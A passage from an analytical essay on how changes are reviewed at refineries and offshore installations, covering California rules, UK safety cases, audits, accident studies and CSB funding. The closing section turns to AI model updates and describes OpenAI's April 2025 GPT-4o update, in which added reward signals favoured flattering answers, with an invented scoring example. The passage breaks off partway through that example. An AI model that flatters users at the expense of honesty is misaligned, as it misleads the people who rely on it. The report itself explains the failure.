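In January 2024 the president of the plant's union branch asked the California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board to extend the rule to such refineries. The board's *Proposed Petition Decision of the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board* (2024) on this request, Petition 601, followed in June. Legislators then passed AB 3258 to include biofuel made from alternative feedstock in the Labor Code's definition of refining. The California Legislature's *SB 966*, an analysis of a later bill, notes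 that the law gave Cal/OSHA and the board until 1 January 2026 to propose and consider new regulations.

In August 2025, Cal/OSHA published a discussion draft, *Inclusion of Renewable Refineries in Section 5189.1*, and took comments until the end of September. A year later, Section 5189.1 still applied only to petroleum refineries. The delay is unfortunate because a plant that has recently switched feedstocks is likely to need more changes as staff learn how it runs.

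SB 966 would require employers to consult workers in writing a plan for their participation in every part of process safety management. The California Legislature's separate cost analysis, *SB 966* (2026), estimates that the state would spend $300,000 to $400,000 on the necessary regulations. An agency would find it harder to weaken a statutory requirement through a settlement. The requirement would also appear to cover biofuel refineries, since the Labor Code now includes them. The bill was still advancing in August 2026, according to CalMatters. Its summary does not mention the definition of a major change, so the two state rules could still differ on the valve even if the bill passes.

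## UK offshore changes that need the regulator's acceptance

Before making a material change to an offshore oil or gas installation in Britain, the duty holder must send the regulator a revised safety case and wait for acceptance. The duty holder is the operator of a production platform, or the owner of a drilling rig or other non-production installation. A Californian refinery, by contrast, approves its own major changes, although it must analyse them more thoroughly than other changes.

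### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform removed the relief valve from a pump for maintenance and covered the open pipe with a metal plate. That evening the night shift, who did not know the valve was missing, started the pump. Light hydrocarbons leaked past the plate and exploded. The explosion and the fires that followed killed 167 people.

Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. According to Burger (2019), in *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)*, his 1990 report recommended that the operator or owner of every installation prepare a safety case and submit it to the regulator for acceptance. Britain made this a legal requirement in 1992 and replaced the regulations in 2005 and 2015. The European Commission based much of its offshore safety directive on the British system.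 The directive then required Britain to write the 2015 regulations and extend them to environmental harm.

The relief valve had been missing for less than a day, so no regulator could have reviewed its removal in time. Cullen's remedy addresses such alterations only indirectly, by requiring the operator to convince the regulator that it has an adequate system for controlling them. Direct approval suits slower and larger alterations. Piper Alpha's owners had also made one of these when they converted the platform, which was designed for oil, to process gas as well.

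### What acceptance means

Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, a safety case must contain enough detail to show that:

- the duty holder's management system is adequate to ensure that it obeys safety law and manages its contractors properly;
- it has adequate arrangements for auditing that system;
- it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident;
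- it has evaluated the risks, and has taken or will take suitable measures to control them.

An operator must send in a safety case at least six months before a production installation starts up. The owner of a drilling rig must do so at least three months before moving the rig into British waters to work. Neither may go ahead until the regulator accepts the case. For oil and gas, the regulator is HSE acting jointly with the government minister responsible for the offshore environment.

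HSE's acceptance of a safety case is a judgement about the document. *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, a set of HSE instructions to inspectors written for the previous regulations, states that acceptance "does not mean that the installation is safe". HSE interprets the duty holder's obligation to "demonstrate" various things as a requirement to show them, not prove them. Inspectors don't check the case against the equipment before accepting it, which is why HSE treats an intentionally misleading case as a serious offence.

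For example, an inspector reading Geismar's 2011 hazard analysis could not have told from the document that one of the seals it listed did not exist.

An inspector can still refuse a case on substantial grounds. HSE treats a case as deficient if the hazard analysis is too weak to support decisions about risk, or if the firm could take further "reasonably practicable" measures to reduce risk. In British law, a measure is reasonably practicable unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Paragraph (l) of OSHA's standard, by contrast, does not require anyone to refuse a change.

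### How regulation 24 works

Regulation 24 of the 2015 regulations requires a duty holder to revise its safety case "when appropriate", which includes whenever there is a material change to the installation. It can make minor revisions itself, and they take effect at once. A revision that makes a material change to the case has no effect until two conditions are met:

1. The duty holder has sent the regulator a version of the whole case that clearly marks the proposed revisions. It must do this at least three months before making them, or six weeks if they relate to a combined operation, in which installations work together in a way that could affect the risk on any of them. The regulator can agree to a shorter period.
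2. The regulator has accepted the revisions.

An operator that wants to use a new gas compressor from 1 September must send the revision by 1 June. If the regulator has not decided by 1 September, the operator has to keep waiting. HSE aims to finish its assessment within the three months but is not legally required to.

The operator may be able to install the compressor before the regulator accepts the revised safety case. HSE told inspectors that, for major modifications, the law does not require acceptance before the work starts, but forbids operating the installation with the modification in use until the regulator has accepted the revision. That guidance predates the 2015 regulations, and the industry's description is stricter. *Guidance on whether a change constitutes a material change*, from the trade association Offshore Energies UK (OEUK), states that a duty holder cannot make a material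 change until the regulator has accepted the updated case. If HSE's reading still holds, the operator can install the compressor over the summer at its own risk. This saves time, but if an inspector objects to a fault in August, the compressor will already be installed.

Under the regulations, moving a production installation to a new location to operate there is always a material change, and so is converting one for non-production use. Converting a non-production installation for production also needs acceptance, under a separate regulation.

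Well operations, such as drilling, are never material changes. They are not low in risk, but a different procedure applies. The well operator must notify the regulator, usually 21 days beforehand, and must not start if the regulator objects. If the regulator does not respond, the work can go ahead, whereas a material change under regulation 24 cannot.

### Orders, appeals and five-year reviews

The regulator can direct a duty holder to revise its safety case if it explains why the revision is necessary and allows at least 28 days for a response. If it rejects the revision the duty holder submits, it can suspend the safety case, and the installation must not operate until the regulator lifts the suspension. The regulator can also prohibit operation if it thinks the measures in a safety case are insufficient to prevent a major accident or limit its effects.

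A duty holder can appeal to the Secretary of State against any of these decisions, or against a refusal to accept a revision. The decision stands during the appeal, so the firm still cannot start using a change the regulator has rejected. This arrangement is slightly awkward for oil and gas, because the regulations also name the Secretary of State as one half of the regulator.

Small changes can add up, so the duty holder must thoroughly review the whole case at least every five years, and whenever the regulator directs. According to HSE's *Thorough Reviews*, the duty holder should take account of all relevant changes and new knowledge since the last review and consider how it could improve its demonstrations. It must normally send HSE a summary within 28 days of finishing the review. The review itself does not need the regulator's acceptance, but if it leads to a material change, regulation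 24 applies.

From 6 April 2026, new regulations extended Britain's offshore requirements to installations that store carbon dioxide or produce hydrogen, according to HSE's *Regulating carbon capture utilisation and storage and offshore hydrogen production*. HSE is the sole regulator for these installations. The wording of regulation 24 did not change, so an operator planning a material change to a carbon dioxide injection platform must also wait for acceptance.

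### Deciding whether a change is material

The regulations do not define "material", so duty holders rely on L154, the official guide that HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)(Safety Case etc) Regulations 2015* (2015) introduces. L154, as quoted by OEUK, describes a material change as one likely to change "the basis on which the original safety case was accepted". Such a change would alter the basis for decisions about controlling risk, or require a review of whether the controls on major hazards are adequate. Under L154, changes in operational management count as well as physical modifications, if they are significant enough. An older guide, L30, covers estuaries and other internal waters, where the 2005 regulations still apply.

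OEUK acknowledges that the decision can be "challenging" and encourages firms to discuss it with HSE. Its guidance gives examples and rates how likely each is to be material on a five-point scale: yes, likely, possible, unlikely or no. It also lists factors that could alter each rating. Applying L154's test and this scale to four invented changes gives roughly the following:

| Change | Material? | Reason |
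|---|---|---|
| Bringing in gas from a new field at a higher pressure than the explosion studies assumed | Yes | The accepted risk assessment no longer applies |
| Fitting a different model of cooling pump that stays within the system's limits | No | The controls on major hazards stay the same |
| Fitting a valve that can isolate a vessel from its only relief valve | Possible | It depends on what else protects the vessel |
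| Cutting the night crew in the control room from two operators to one | Possible | It depends on whether the case relies on two |

Whether the isolating valve needs the regulator's acceptance depends on the rest of the design. If the safety case relies on the relief valve to protect the vessel, the new valve undermines an accepted control, and the change looks material. If the same project gives the vessel its own relief valve, the basis for controlling the risk may not change, and the firm could reasonably handle the change itself.

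Either answer depends on somebody noticing the blocked relief path, and the reviewers at Geismar did not notice it. L154's test is more sensible for harmless new equipment than California's 2017 definition of a major change, but it relies more on the reviewer.

To assess a cut in control room staffing, a firm would check the emergency arrangements in the accepted safety case. If the case has one operator shutting down the wells while the other directs the evacuation, removing either operator changes the basis on which the regulator accepted it. If the case specifies only "adequate" staffing, the firm has little to compare the change with. A vague safety case therefore gives the firm more freedom to make changes later, much as a vague design specification makes it easier to call a part a replacement in kind.

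Firms closing down old platforms have had particular trouble with the test. *Guidance for UK Safety Case Compliance for Offshore Installations in Late Life* (McKay and Sentance, 2018) describes the experience of six operators, which a group of companies collected. One lesson was that a duty holder needs to find out how the regulator interprets "material change". Even a change in the number or size of ships visiting the platform could require a new submission if the safety case had not allowed for it.

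Firms are advised to settle the engineering plan early and include all the decommissioning work in the submission. HSE lets a firm describe every major revision it already knows about in one document and specify when each will take effect, so a firm that plans well can wait for acceptance less often. The risk is that contractors alter the plan after the regulator has accepted a later stage based on it.

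### Changes the regulator does not see

If a duty holder decides that a change is not material, it follows its own MOC procedure, much as an American plant would, and does not have to send HSE the form. Most pump swaps, alarm adjustments and temporary clamps are presumably handled this way, so HSE decides only on the changes that the duty holder judges to be material.

An example shows how much that limits the benefit. Suppose 100 proposed changes each contain a hidden hazard, and the firm's own reviewers find 80 of them. The firm sends five of the remaining 20 changes to the regulator as material, and inspectors spot the hazard in three, bringing the total found to 83. The regulator could not have found the other 15 because the firm classed those changes as minor. The three it found may matter more than most, since material changes are more likely to involve the worst accidents. But a regulator's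 review of the largest projects would not by itself make a firm with a poor review process safe.

The regulator also has some influence over changes that do not need its acceptance. According to McKay and Sentance, a safety case's description of the management system should cover the firm's MOC procedure, including organisational change. The law requires the duty holder to follow the procedures described in its safety case if they may affect safety or the environment. Breaking the firm's own change procedure can therefore be a crime, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. Esso broke its internal rules when it moved the Longford engineers without a risk assessment. An offshore duty holder in Britain that did the same could face prosecution even if the move was not a material change.

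The law allows for emergencies by giving a duty holder a defence if it can prove that following the safety case would not have been in the best interests of safety and that there was no time to revise it. A firm that simply planned a job late would struggle to prove the first point.

A firm might still label a change as minor to avoid a three-month delay. HSE could discover this during an inspection or from the summary of a five-year review. Workers can also report concerns confidentially, and duty holders must tell them how. These checks mostly happen after the change, so they are better at deterring mislabelling than at preventing the accidents it could cause.

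### The independent verifier

A verifier, who is an independent and competent person or organisation, can also scrutinise offshore changes. The verifier examines and tests the equipment on which major accident safety depends, studies its design documents, looks at work in progress and recommends repairs. This equipment includes anything whose failure could cause a major accident, anything meant to prevent one or limit its effects, and the relevant computer programs. A verifier could therefore examine a modification to a relief system even if the firm never sends it to HSE.

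Verifiers must not examine anything they are or have been responsible for. They must also be independent enough of the management responsible for it that they can remain objective. The Flixborough Court had recommended something similar for pressure systems. If a duty holder makes a material change to its safety case, it must refer the change to the verifier for comment and tell the regulator the outcome if asked.

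The verifier has no power to stop a change. It reports to the duty holder, who must take appropriate action and keep a record. HSE notes that, under the 2005 regulations, the verifier had no legal duties of its own, because the operator or owner had the duty to run an effective scheme. The 2015 regulations follow the same pattern. HSE can take action against a duty holder whose verifier lacks competence or independence, but the duty holder selects the verifier, and the verifier may be reluctant to lose the contract.

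The verifier's usefulness also depends on what it is asked to check. At Geismar, a verifier that tested only the relief valve would have missed the danger to the idle reboiler.

### Onshore plants under COMAH

Britain regulates chemical plants and refineries on land mainly under a different set of rules, the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH). Sites with the largest quantities of dangerous substances must prepare a safety report, which resembles a safety case. HSE and the environmental regulator examine the report and tell the operator their conclusions, but they do not accept it in the way they accept an offshore case.

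An onshore operator planning a modification with significant consequences for major accident hazards must review its safety report, revise it if necessary, and inform the regulators beforehand. It does not have to wait for their agreement, although they must prohibit operation if they find the safety measures seriously deficient. The operator of a new site must wait for the regulators' conclusions before starting to build or operate. Offshore, a material change cannot go ahead until the regulator accepts it, so a slow review delays the work, which would not happen with an ordinary modification to an existing onshore plant.

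COMAH therefore falls between the offshore regulations and OSHA's rule, which does not require a firm to report changes at all.

Burger justifies the offshore system as an extra level of control suited to the potential for major accidents there. Workers on a platform live beside the hazard and can't drive away from a fire, which supports stricter rules. But an onshore explosion, like the one at Flixborough, can do far more damage outside the site than one offshore. The stricter offshore rules seem to result at least as much from the Piper Alpha disaster as from any calculation of where outside approval would prevent the most harm.

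### Cost and delay

Industry's most obvious complaint about acceptance is that it takes time and money. The best available cost figures come from the switch to the 2015 regulations, when duty holders had to update their safety cases and have them reassessed. The cost analysis in HSE's *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)* estimates that this cost about £140,000 per production installation and £120,000 per non-production installation. The regulator charged another £8,100 per installation on average, though some assessments cost several tens of thousands of pounds.

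Between July 2015 and July 2018, 320 installations made the switch, so the regulator dealt with an average of about nine a month. The switch cost industry about £43 million. This is only a rough guide to the cost of a material change, because much of the money went on new environmental paperwork and telling staff about the new rules, and a complicated engineering change might need far more analysis.

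Delay could easily cost more than the assessment. Suppose a new compressor would earn £50,000 a day, and the regulator takes a month longer than planned. The operator loses

*30 × £50,000 = £1.5 million*

which is about 185 times the average charge during the switch. The firm can reduce this risk by talking to HSE early and submitting well before the deadline. It cannot remove the risk, because HSE has no deadline of its own. Some of the lost time may also be worth the money, if inspectors use it to find a hazard that the firm missed.

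Nobody seems to have published figures on how many material changes duty holders submit each year, how often the regulator refuses them or how long its assessments take, so it is hard to judge whether the delays are serious or the reviews are strict. Refusal counts alone would not show how strict the reviews are, because HSE can ask for more information and changes during its assessment, and a firm may fix a bad proposal before anyone formally rejects it. A low refusal rate could mean that this process works well or that inspectors accept nearly everything. It would be more useful to know how often proposals changed substantially because of inspectors' questions.

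HSE's own review relied mainly on opinion. Burger asked duty holders, safety representatives and inspectors whether a safety case is the most effective way to control major accident hazards offshore. Of those who answered, 20 of 21 duty holders, 12 of 14 safety representatives and 13 of 14 inspectors agreed that it is. The review concluded that the system had achieved its objective.

The firms that pay for the system support it strongly, even though they would have most to gain from criticising it. But the samples were small, and the respondents had worked with safety cases for years and may have had little experience of anything else. The question was also about safety cases in general, so a duty holder could value writing one and still doubt that waiting for HSE to accept each material change adds much. The survey does not show how many accidents the system has prevented, which would require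 a comparison with places that regulate differently, such as the United States.

### Thousand-page safety cases

Another objection is that firms end up writing safety cases for the regulator rather than for the people on the platform. The one duty holder who disagreed in Burger's survey complained of a "safety case that few people read". Burger gave this complaint little weight because no other respondent made it. That seems too dismissive, because the same review reports a general feeling that safety cases were still growing and becoming less usable.

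*The problem with safety cases*, published by the consultancy DNV in April 2022, describes the same trend. DNV found that firms keep adding information because they think more will satisfy the regulator, and that many safety cases exceed 1,000 pages. It has cut several to about 300 pages. HSE received the shorter versions well and did not require a material change submission, presumably because the basis for acceptance was the same. DNV sells this service, so it has an interest in describing the problem as serious, but its experience suggests that much of the length comes from firms' caution rather than from HSE's requirements.

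Needing the regulator's acceptance can lead a firm to put too much in its safety case for fear of refusal. It can also help, because an inspector who cannot follow the argument can send the case back. In DNV's view, safety cases have improved offshore design and operation by making owners understand the hazards on their own installations. A firm can get that benefit from writing the case, but it may do the work properly only because it has to submit it.

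The length of a safety case also affects later change reviews. In recent reviews and audits, DNV found that firms' MOC procedures often missed minor changes needed in the safety case because staff could not easily find every passage that a modification affected. Drawings in the case also went out of date when someone updated the originals elsewhere. When such a firm proposes a material change, it marks up a document that no longer quite matches the platform, and HSE judges the proposal against that document. The five-yearly review should correct the errors, and some of DNV's examples came from such reviews, but by then HSE may have accepted several changes based on an inaccurate case.

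## Judging whether a firm's change review works

Firms approve most of their own changes under all three arrangements, even the British offshore one, so somebody has to check whether their reviews work. The audit OSHA requires every three years should do this, but the standard does not specify how an auditor should test the change procedure.

### Tracing changes in both directions

An auditor can start with a walk-down, picking out visible alterations and asking for the form that approved each one. The auditor then samples completed forms and inspects each job to see whether the fitters built what the reviewers approved and met any conditions. At Williams Geismar, this second check would have taken minutes, because anyone looking at the standby reboiler could have seen that it had no seal.

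The auditor should also compare the date of the last approval with the date the altered equipment started up. At Geismar, this would have shown that approval came weeks after start-up. The control room log is a safer source for the start-up date than the form, because someone who fills in a form late may also backdate it.

The auditor should sample changes at random, because a list of recent projects supplied by the site manager will mostly show projects that went through the system. The sample should also cover more than equipment changes. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre counts removals, new values for process variables, revised procedures and altered management roles as changes that can affect accident risk. An auditor can find these only by comparing current settings, instructions and staff rosters with older ones.

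### Four missing forms in a sample of 40

Suppose an auditor samples 40 alterations at random and finds that 4 have no form. The estimated rate of unreviewed changes is

*4 / 40 = 10%*

The true rate could be quite different, because 40 is a small sample. The usual textbook formula gives a standard error of

*√(0.1 × 0.9 / 40) = 0.047*

and therefore a 95% range of about 1% to 19%. But this formula works badly when the count is as low as four. Wilson's method, which suits small counts better, gives about 4% to 23%. If the site made 400 alterations that year, the best estimate is that 40 went unreviewed, and the plausible range is 16 to 92.

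The site's own figures could still look perfect. If staff had completed all of its 360 or so forms, a monthly chart would show 100% and leave out the 40 changes that had no form. Rewarding managers for a high completion rate could make matters worse, since the easiest way to keep the rate up is not to open a form for an awkward job.

Small samples also make it hard to measure progress. If the next audit finds two missing forms in 40, the rate seems to have halved, but chance alone could easily produce that difference. To detect a real fall from 10% to 5% reliably, the auditor would need to sample more than 400 alterations each time, which at this site means checking all of them. Even a sample of 40 with no missing forms is not conclusive, because a site that fails to review 7% of its changes would produce that result about one time in 20.

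Suppose the last signature on 6 of the 36 forms is later than the start-up date. Then only 30 of the 40 alterations, or 75%, were approved in time.

### Whether the reviewers find the hazards

A form can be complete and on time even though its reviewers missed the hazard. To test for this, the firm can give a sample of approved changes to a second team that has not seen the first team's conclusions. Suppose the second team finds 15 hazards, of which the first team had found 12. If the teams worked independently, the first team's chance of finding any given hazard is about

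*12 / 15 = 80%*

The share of hazards that review finds before start-up is then roughly

*0.75 × 0.80 = 60%*

at a site whose chart shows 100%. The true figure is probably lower. Two teams from the same firm tend to overlook the same things, as two of Geismar's hazard analysis teams did. The calculation also assumes that hazardous changes are no more likely than harmless ones to lack a form.

A second review takes specialists' time, so a firm may do it only occasionally. Between second reviews, it can track how often reviewers amend or refuse a proposal and the age of the oldest unfinished action. Safety specialists call measures like these leading indicators because they can give warning before an accident, whereas lagging indicators are counts of leaks and fires that have already happened.

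### Change review in accident statistics

Audits can show whether a firm follows its procedure and how well its reviewers work, but not how many accidents the reviews prevent. Most published evidence on that question comes from studies that count the failings behind past accidents.

In *Factors contributing to US chemical plant process safety incidents* (2021), Wang, Henriksen and colleagues examined 79 serious incidents at American chemical manufacturers. They took the cases from CSB investigations and companies' internal reports, and recorded which of 18 factors had contributed to each. The American Chemistry Council sponsored the work. The paper also summarises an earlier survey by Bhusari and colleagues of 81 incidents in 14 industries, which looked separately at ten chemical plant accidents.

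In *From Reports to Insights*, Al-Douri, Farmer and colleagues (2026) studied 81 incidents between March 2020 and January 2025 that the CSB had summarised but not fully investigated. The incidents killed 14 people and caused $3.5 billion in property damage. For each, the researchers drew a chain of causes and chose a single primary factor.

| Study | Sample | Most common factors | Place of change review |
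|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 79 incidents at US chemical manufacturers | Design; preventive maintenance; safeguards | Outside the top three |
| Bhusari and colleagues | 81 incidents in 14 industries | Safety culture; emergency preparedness; mechanical integrity | Outside the top three |
| Bhusari and colleagues | 10 chemical plant accidents | Six factors, including safety culture and training | One of the six |
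| Al-Douri and colleagues | 81 incidents without a full CSB investigation | Asset integrity (27%); human and organisational factors (23%); operating procedures (14%) | One of several factors sharing the other 36% |

Change review is therefore a recurring weakness, but probably not the most common one. Reading more into the rankings would be unwise, because they depend heavily on how researchers classify each accident. Primatech, a safety consultancy, summarises another analysis of CSB investigations, in which the average incident involved five different problems and some involved as many as 13. A researcher who has to choose one primary factor leaves out most of these problems.

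The categories also overlap. A researcher could classify Geismar as a failure of change review, hazard analysis or design. Al-Douri and colleagues use a definition of design that includes a statement that later modifications often introduce unintended hazards, so some failed change reviews may well count as design faults. Clairton might not count as a change review failure, because the CSB made no finding about change review there.

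Better incident databases would make it easier to judge whether change reviews work. Wang and colleagues considered several, including eMARS, the European Union's register of major accidents, and concluded that none held enough information for an adequate analysis by industry. They describe a Dutch study that partly addressed the problem by having one agency analyse 326 incidents from 2014 to 2018 with a single technique, which reduced the effect of differences between investigators.

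### What accident counts leave out

Even a perfectly classified set of accidents would not show how well change review works, because it leaves out the changes that firms reviewed and then made safely. Suppose that an industry makes 100,000 changes in a year and reviews 95,000 of them. Six accidents follow reviewed changes and four follow unreviewed ones. Most of the accidents followed a review, so a sceptic might conclude that reviews are useless. But the accident rates are

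*reviewed: 6 / 95,000, or about 1 in 16,000*

*unreviewed: 4 / 5,000, or 1 in 1,250*

An unreviewed change was about 13 times as likely to lead to an accident as a reviewed one. This does not prove that reviews caused the lower accident rate, because sites that skip reviews may also neglect maintenance. American regulators cannot even calculate this ratio, because firms do not have to report how many changes they make.

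The choice of accidents also affects the results. The CSB gives priority to the most serious incidents, and its full investigations cover management in much more depth than its short summaries do. Al-Douri and colleagues found no incident in which regulation or regulatory oversight was a factor, but the summaries may simply not have covered it.

Citations are another, more limited measure. Wang and colleagues also examined OSHA's records for chemical manufacturers from 2010 to August 2020, and found that the most common violations overlapped with the most common factors in accidents. They suggest that firms could use this to decide where to spend money on safety. However, some of the overlap may arise because inspectors come after an accident and cite the failings it exposed. Citation counts also reflect missing reviews more than bad ones, because an inspector can easily show that a form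 does not exist, but paragraph (l) does not require the firm to reach a sound conclusion.

### The CSB's case for a safety case regime in California

A bad review can lead to no citation, as happened at Chevron's Richmond refinery. According to the Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2014), staff had recommended using a more corrosion-resistant metal to replace all of the pipe that later burst. In 2006 a change review limited the replacement to a small section. The part that Chevron left in place failed in the 2012 fire.

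The CSB blamed the rule itself. A firm can comply with the change review element by completing a review, without carrying out effective recommendations or controlling the hazard, so the CSB called it "essentially an activity-based requirement". The CSB made the same complaint about most of the federal and Californian standards. In its view, regulators had meant them to set goals, but in practice they were lists of tasks, and changing them took years of rulemaking. It preferred the safety case regimes of Britain, Australia and Norway, where a firm has to demonstrate to technically skilled inspectors that it has reduced its risks as far as reasonably practicable.

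It recommended that California restructure its refinery rules. Among other things, it wanted:

- the regulator's technical staff to review each refinery's hazard analysis thoroughly, and to carry out preventive audits and inspections;
- refineries to look for inherently safer options in every change review;
- elected worker representatives to have a legal role in change reviews that went beyond consultation;
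- the state to guarantee continuing funds for a competent regulator.

Even if California had adopted the whole recommendation, refineries would not have needed the regulator to accept each major change before they made it, so they would have had more freedom than offshore operators have under regulation 24.

The proposal was controversial within the CSB. Its board issued a motion to postpone in January 2014, and the staff attached a response to the report they published that May. One practical objection is that a safety case regime needs inspectors who can judge the documents. The CSB had found that Cal/OSHA could not afford a well-staffed team with the right mix of skills. If overstretched inspectors accept nearly everything, a weak analysis gains official approval. The CSB reasonably asked for secure funding, but a legislature can later cut a regulator's budget without removing its duty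 to review.

A safety case can also repeat the firm's mistakes. Chevron's hazard analysis had not identified sulfidation corrosion, so a safety case based on it would probably have omitted the hazard too. An outside reader might have helped here. The CSB says this type of corrosion is present at every refinery that processes crude oil, so a competent inspector should have noticed that it was missing. An unusual hazard like Geismar's would be much harder to spot from a document.

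The Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* records that the board closed the proposal on 28 July 2021 as "Acceptable Alternative Action", because California's 2017 refinery rule had introduced several of the measures it wanted. The board acknowledged that the rule does not require refineries to send their hazard analyses to the regulator, or the regulator to review them or carry out inspections. But it thought that the employer's own audit every three years, together with the regulator's power to request documents, generally met the same objectives.

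That conclusion is hard to accept. The proposal's main purpose was to have someone outside the firm judge its analysis, which an employer's audit of itself does not do. The board also reasoned that the public could already obtain process safety information, but the Torrance residents who later requested an analysis received one with every answer blacked out. An important item for change review is missing from the board's list of omissions. California requires a search for inherently safer options only for major changes, whereas the CSB had wanted one in every review.

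### Comparing the North Sea with American waters

Comparing offshore accident rates in the North Sea and the United States would be the most direct test of outside approval, but a simple comparison would be misleading because the regions differ in weather, water depth, the size and age of platforms, and the number of people on board. The definition of a reportable leak may also differ. The result could also depend on whether researchers counted accidents per platform or per hour worked.

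Disasters are also too rare to show which of two regions has better rules. Suppose one region averages a disaster every 10 years, and the other, with better rules, averages one every 20. Over 30 years, they would have 3 and 1.5 disasters on average. But if disasters occur independently, there is still about a 1 in 3 chance that the region with better rules would have at least as many as the other. Researchers would do better to compare gas leaks, which are far more common, provided both regions recorded them in the same way.

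Comparing Britain before and after 1992 avoids some of these problems, but firms also learned from Piper Alpha and improved their equipment over the same period, so researchers could not attribute a fall in accidents to safety cases alone.

Marsh's 2020 review of the industry's largest losses, which Wang and colleagues quote, found that the best sites had avoided losses "across a range of external regulatory standards". This suggests that the rules are not decisive for the best firms, but it does not show that they make no difference elsewhere. Outside approval might matter more for firms with weak safety management, which regulators worry about most.

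### Outside audits under EPA's rules

A third-party audit is a compromise between a firm checking itself and a regulator approving its changes. The firm still makes its own decisions, but an outsider checks whether it followed the rules. EPA's position on these audits has changed with each administration. It introduced them in January 2017, rescinded most of that year's new prevention requirements in December 2019, and brought the audits back in March 2024.

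The 2024 duty falls mainly on sites that have already had a reportable accident. This concentrates effort on firms with a known problem, but it does nothing to expose poor change reviews at firms that have not yet had such an accident.

On 24 February 2026, EPA proposed either ending the audit requirement immediately or keeping a modified version for ten years. It estimates that firms would save $7.5 million a year under the first option and $1.9 million under the second. The larger figure is about 3% of the roughly $240 million a year that EPA expects the whole proposal to save. Most of that total, about $169 million, would come from no longer requiring existing plants to adopt measures after analysing safer technologies.

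The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Proposed to Revise Its Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) notes that new facilities would still have to do that analysis. But EPA suggested removing or amending the requirement that firms give employees a way to report unaddressed hazards. Such reports could help reveal changes that were never reviewed.

EPA says it wants to avoid duplication, match OSHA's standard more closely, and remove burdensome requirements when no specific data show that they reduce accidents. Nobody has shown that third-party audits prevent accidents, but the 2024 rule was less than two years old when EPA made the proposal, and serious accidents are rare, so such data could hardly exist yet. Few new safety requirements could pass this test. A better argument against the audits is that an auditor the firm chooses and pays may be reluctant to criticise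 it, which is also a weakness of the offshore verifier. That might justify changing who appoints the auditor, but EPA's first option would abolish the role.

The CSB warned that the proposal would be "a significant step backwards", according to a June 2026 Maui News story, *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters*. EPA held a hearing on 10 March and extended the comment deadline to 11 May. In late September, *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, from Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes the changes, still described them as a proposal. EPA appears not to have issued a final rule by early December, so the 2024 requirements remain in place for now.

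### The attempt to close the CSB

The White House has also been trying to close the CSB, which has fewer than 50 employees and a budget of about $14 million. Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board faces elimination in White House FY 2026 budget proposal* reports that the White House planned to shut the agency by 30 September 2026, at a cost of about $844,000. The White House argued in its budget request that the CSB duplicates work that EPA and OSHA can do and recommends policies it has no power to create or enforce.

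Congress kept funding the Chemical Safety Board. The Senate committee approved $14.4 million, compared with $8.2 million in the House bill, according to Safety+Health's *Senate committee advances bill that would preserve Chemical Safety Board funding*. The law that President Trump signed on 23 January 2026 provided $14 million, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget* (2026). That was $400,000 less than the year before.

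The Chemical Safety Board's *Budget Request FY 2027* states that the President proposes $0 for its funding. OPB (2026), a public broadcaster in Oregon, counts this as his sixth attempt to defund the agency since 2017.

The claim of duplication is weak. Jordan Barab, a former deputy head of OSHA, said in the June story that OSHA and EPA mainly determine whether a firm broke existing rules, while the CSB can examine causes that no rule covers. The Louisville explosion supports his point. The factory was outside both agencies' process safety rules, so an inquiry into violations would have had little reason to examine its unfinished change reviews.

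Some of the firms the CSB investigates also want to keep it. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts* reports that the American Chemistry Council is opposing the cuts. In the same article, Courtney Malveaux, a lawyer who advises companies on safety rules, said companies rely heavily on the CSB's recommendations and do not expect OSHA to replace them.

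Closing the CSB would also remove much of the evidence on change review. Wang and colleagues drew part of their sample from its investigations, and Al-Douri and colleagues drew all of theirs from its summaries. Companies' internal reports could not replace this evidence, because firms choose which ones to share.

The House again included $14 million for the CSB in its 2027 bill, according to *Gluesenkamp Perez Urges Senate to Fund the Independent Watchdog Chemical Safety Board* (Office of Rep. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, 2026). Gluesenkamp Perez had pressed for the money, and in July she asked senators to match it, citing a May accident at a mill in Longview, Washington, where CSB investigators arrived the next day. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version of the bill on 12 November, six weeks after the fiscal year began.

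## How AI developers review changes now

A company that runs an AI model can change it while people are using it. Engineers can train the model further, which alters its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. They can edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. They can also adjust the filters that block dangerous requests, connect the model to new tools, or give new users access to it.

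The company can also revise its safety framework, its published policy on which risks it tests for and what safeguards it will apply. A revision changes the standard for judging the company's next model but doesn't alter existing models, much as if a refinery rewrote its safe operating limits.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In spring 2025, GPT-4o was the main model in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updated the model. Engineers often tested many small adjustments to the training separately, combined them into one model, and evaluated that model before launch.

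The April update to ChatGPT combined changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, the chatbot's memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Reward signals score the model's answers during training, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their welfare.

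An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a new signal based on users' reactions scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If the new signal counts for 20% of the total, the scores are

*honest: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72*

*flattering: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66*

and training still favours the honest answer. Now suppose engineers add a second signal with the same preferences and the same weight. The main signal falls to 60% of the total, and the scores become

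*honest: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64*

*flattering: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72*

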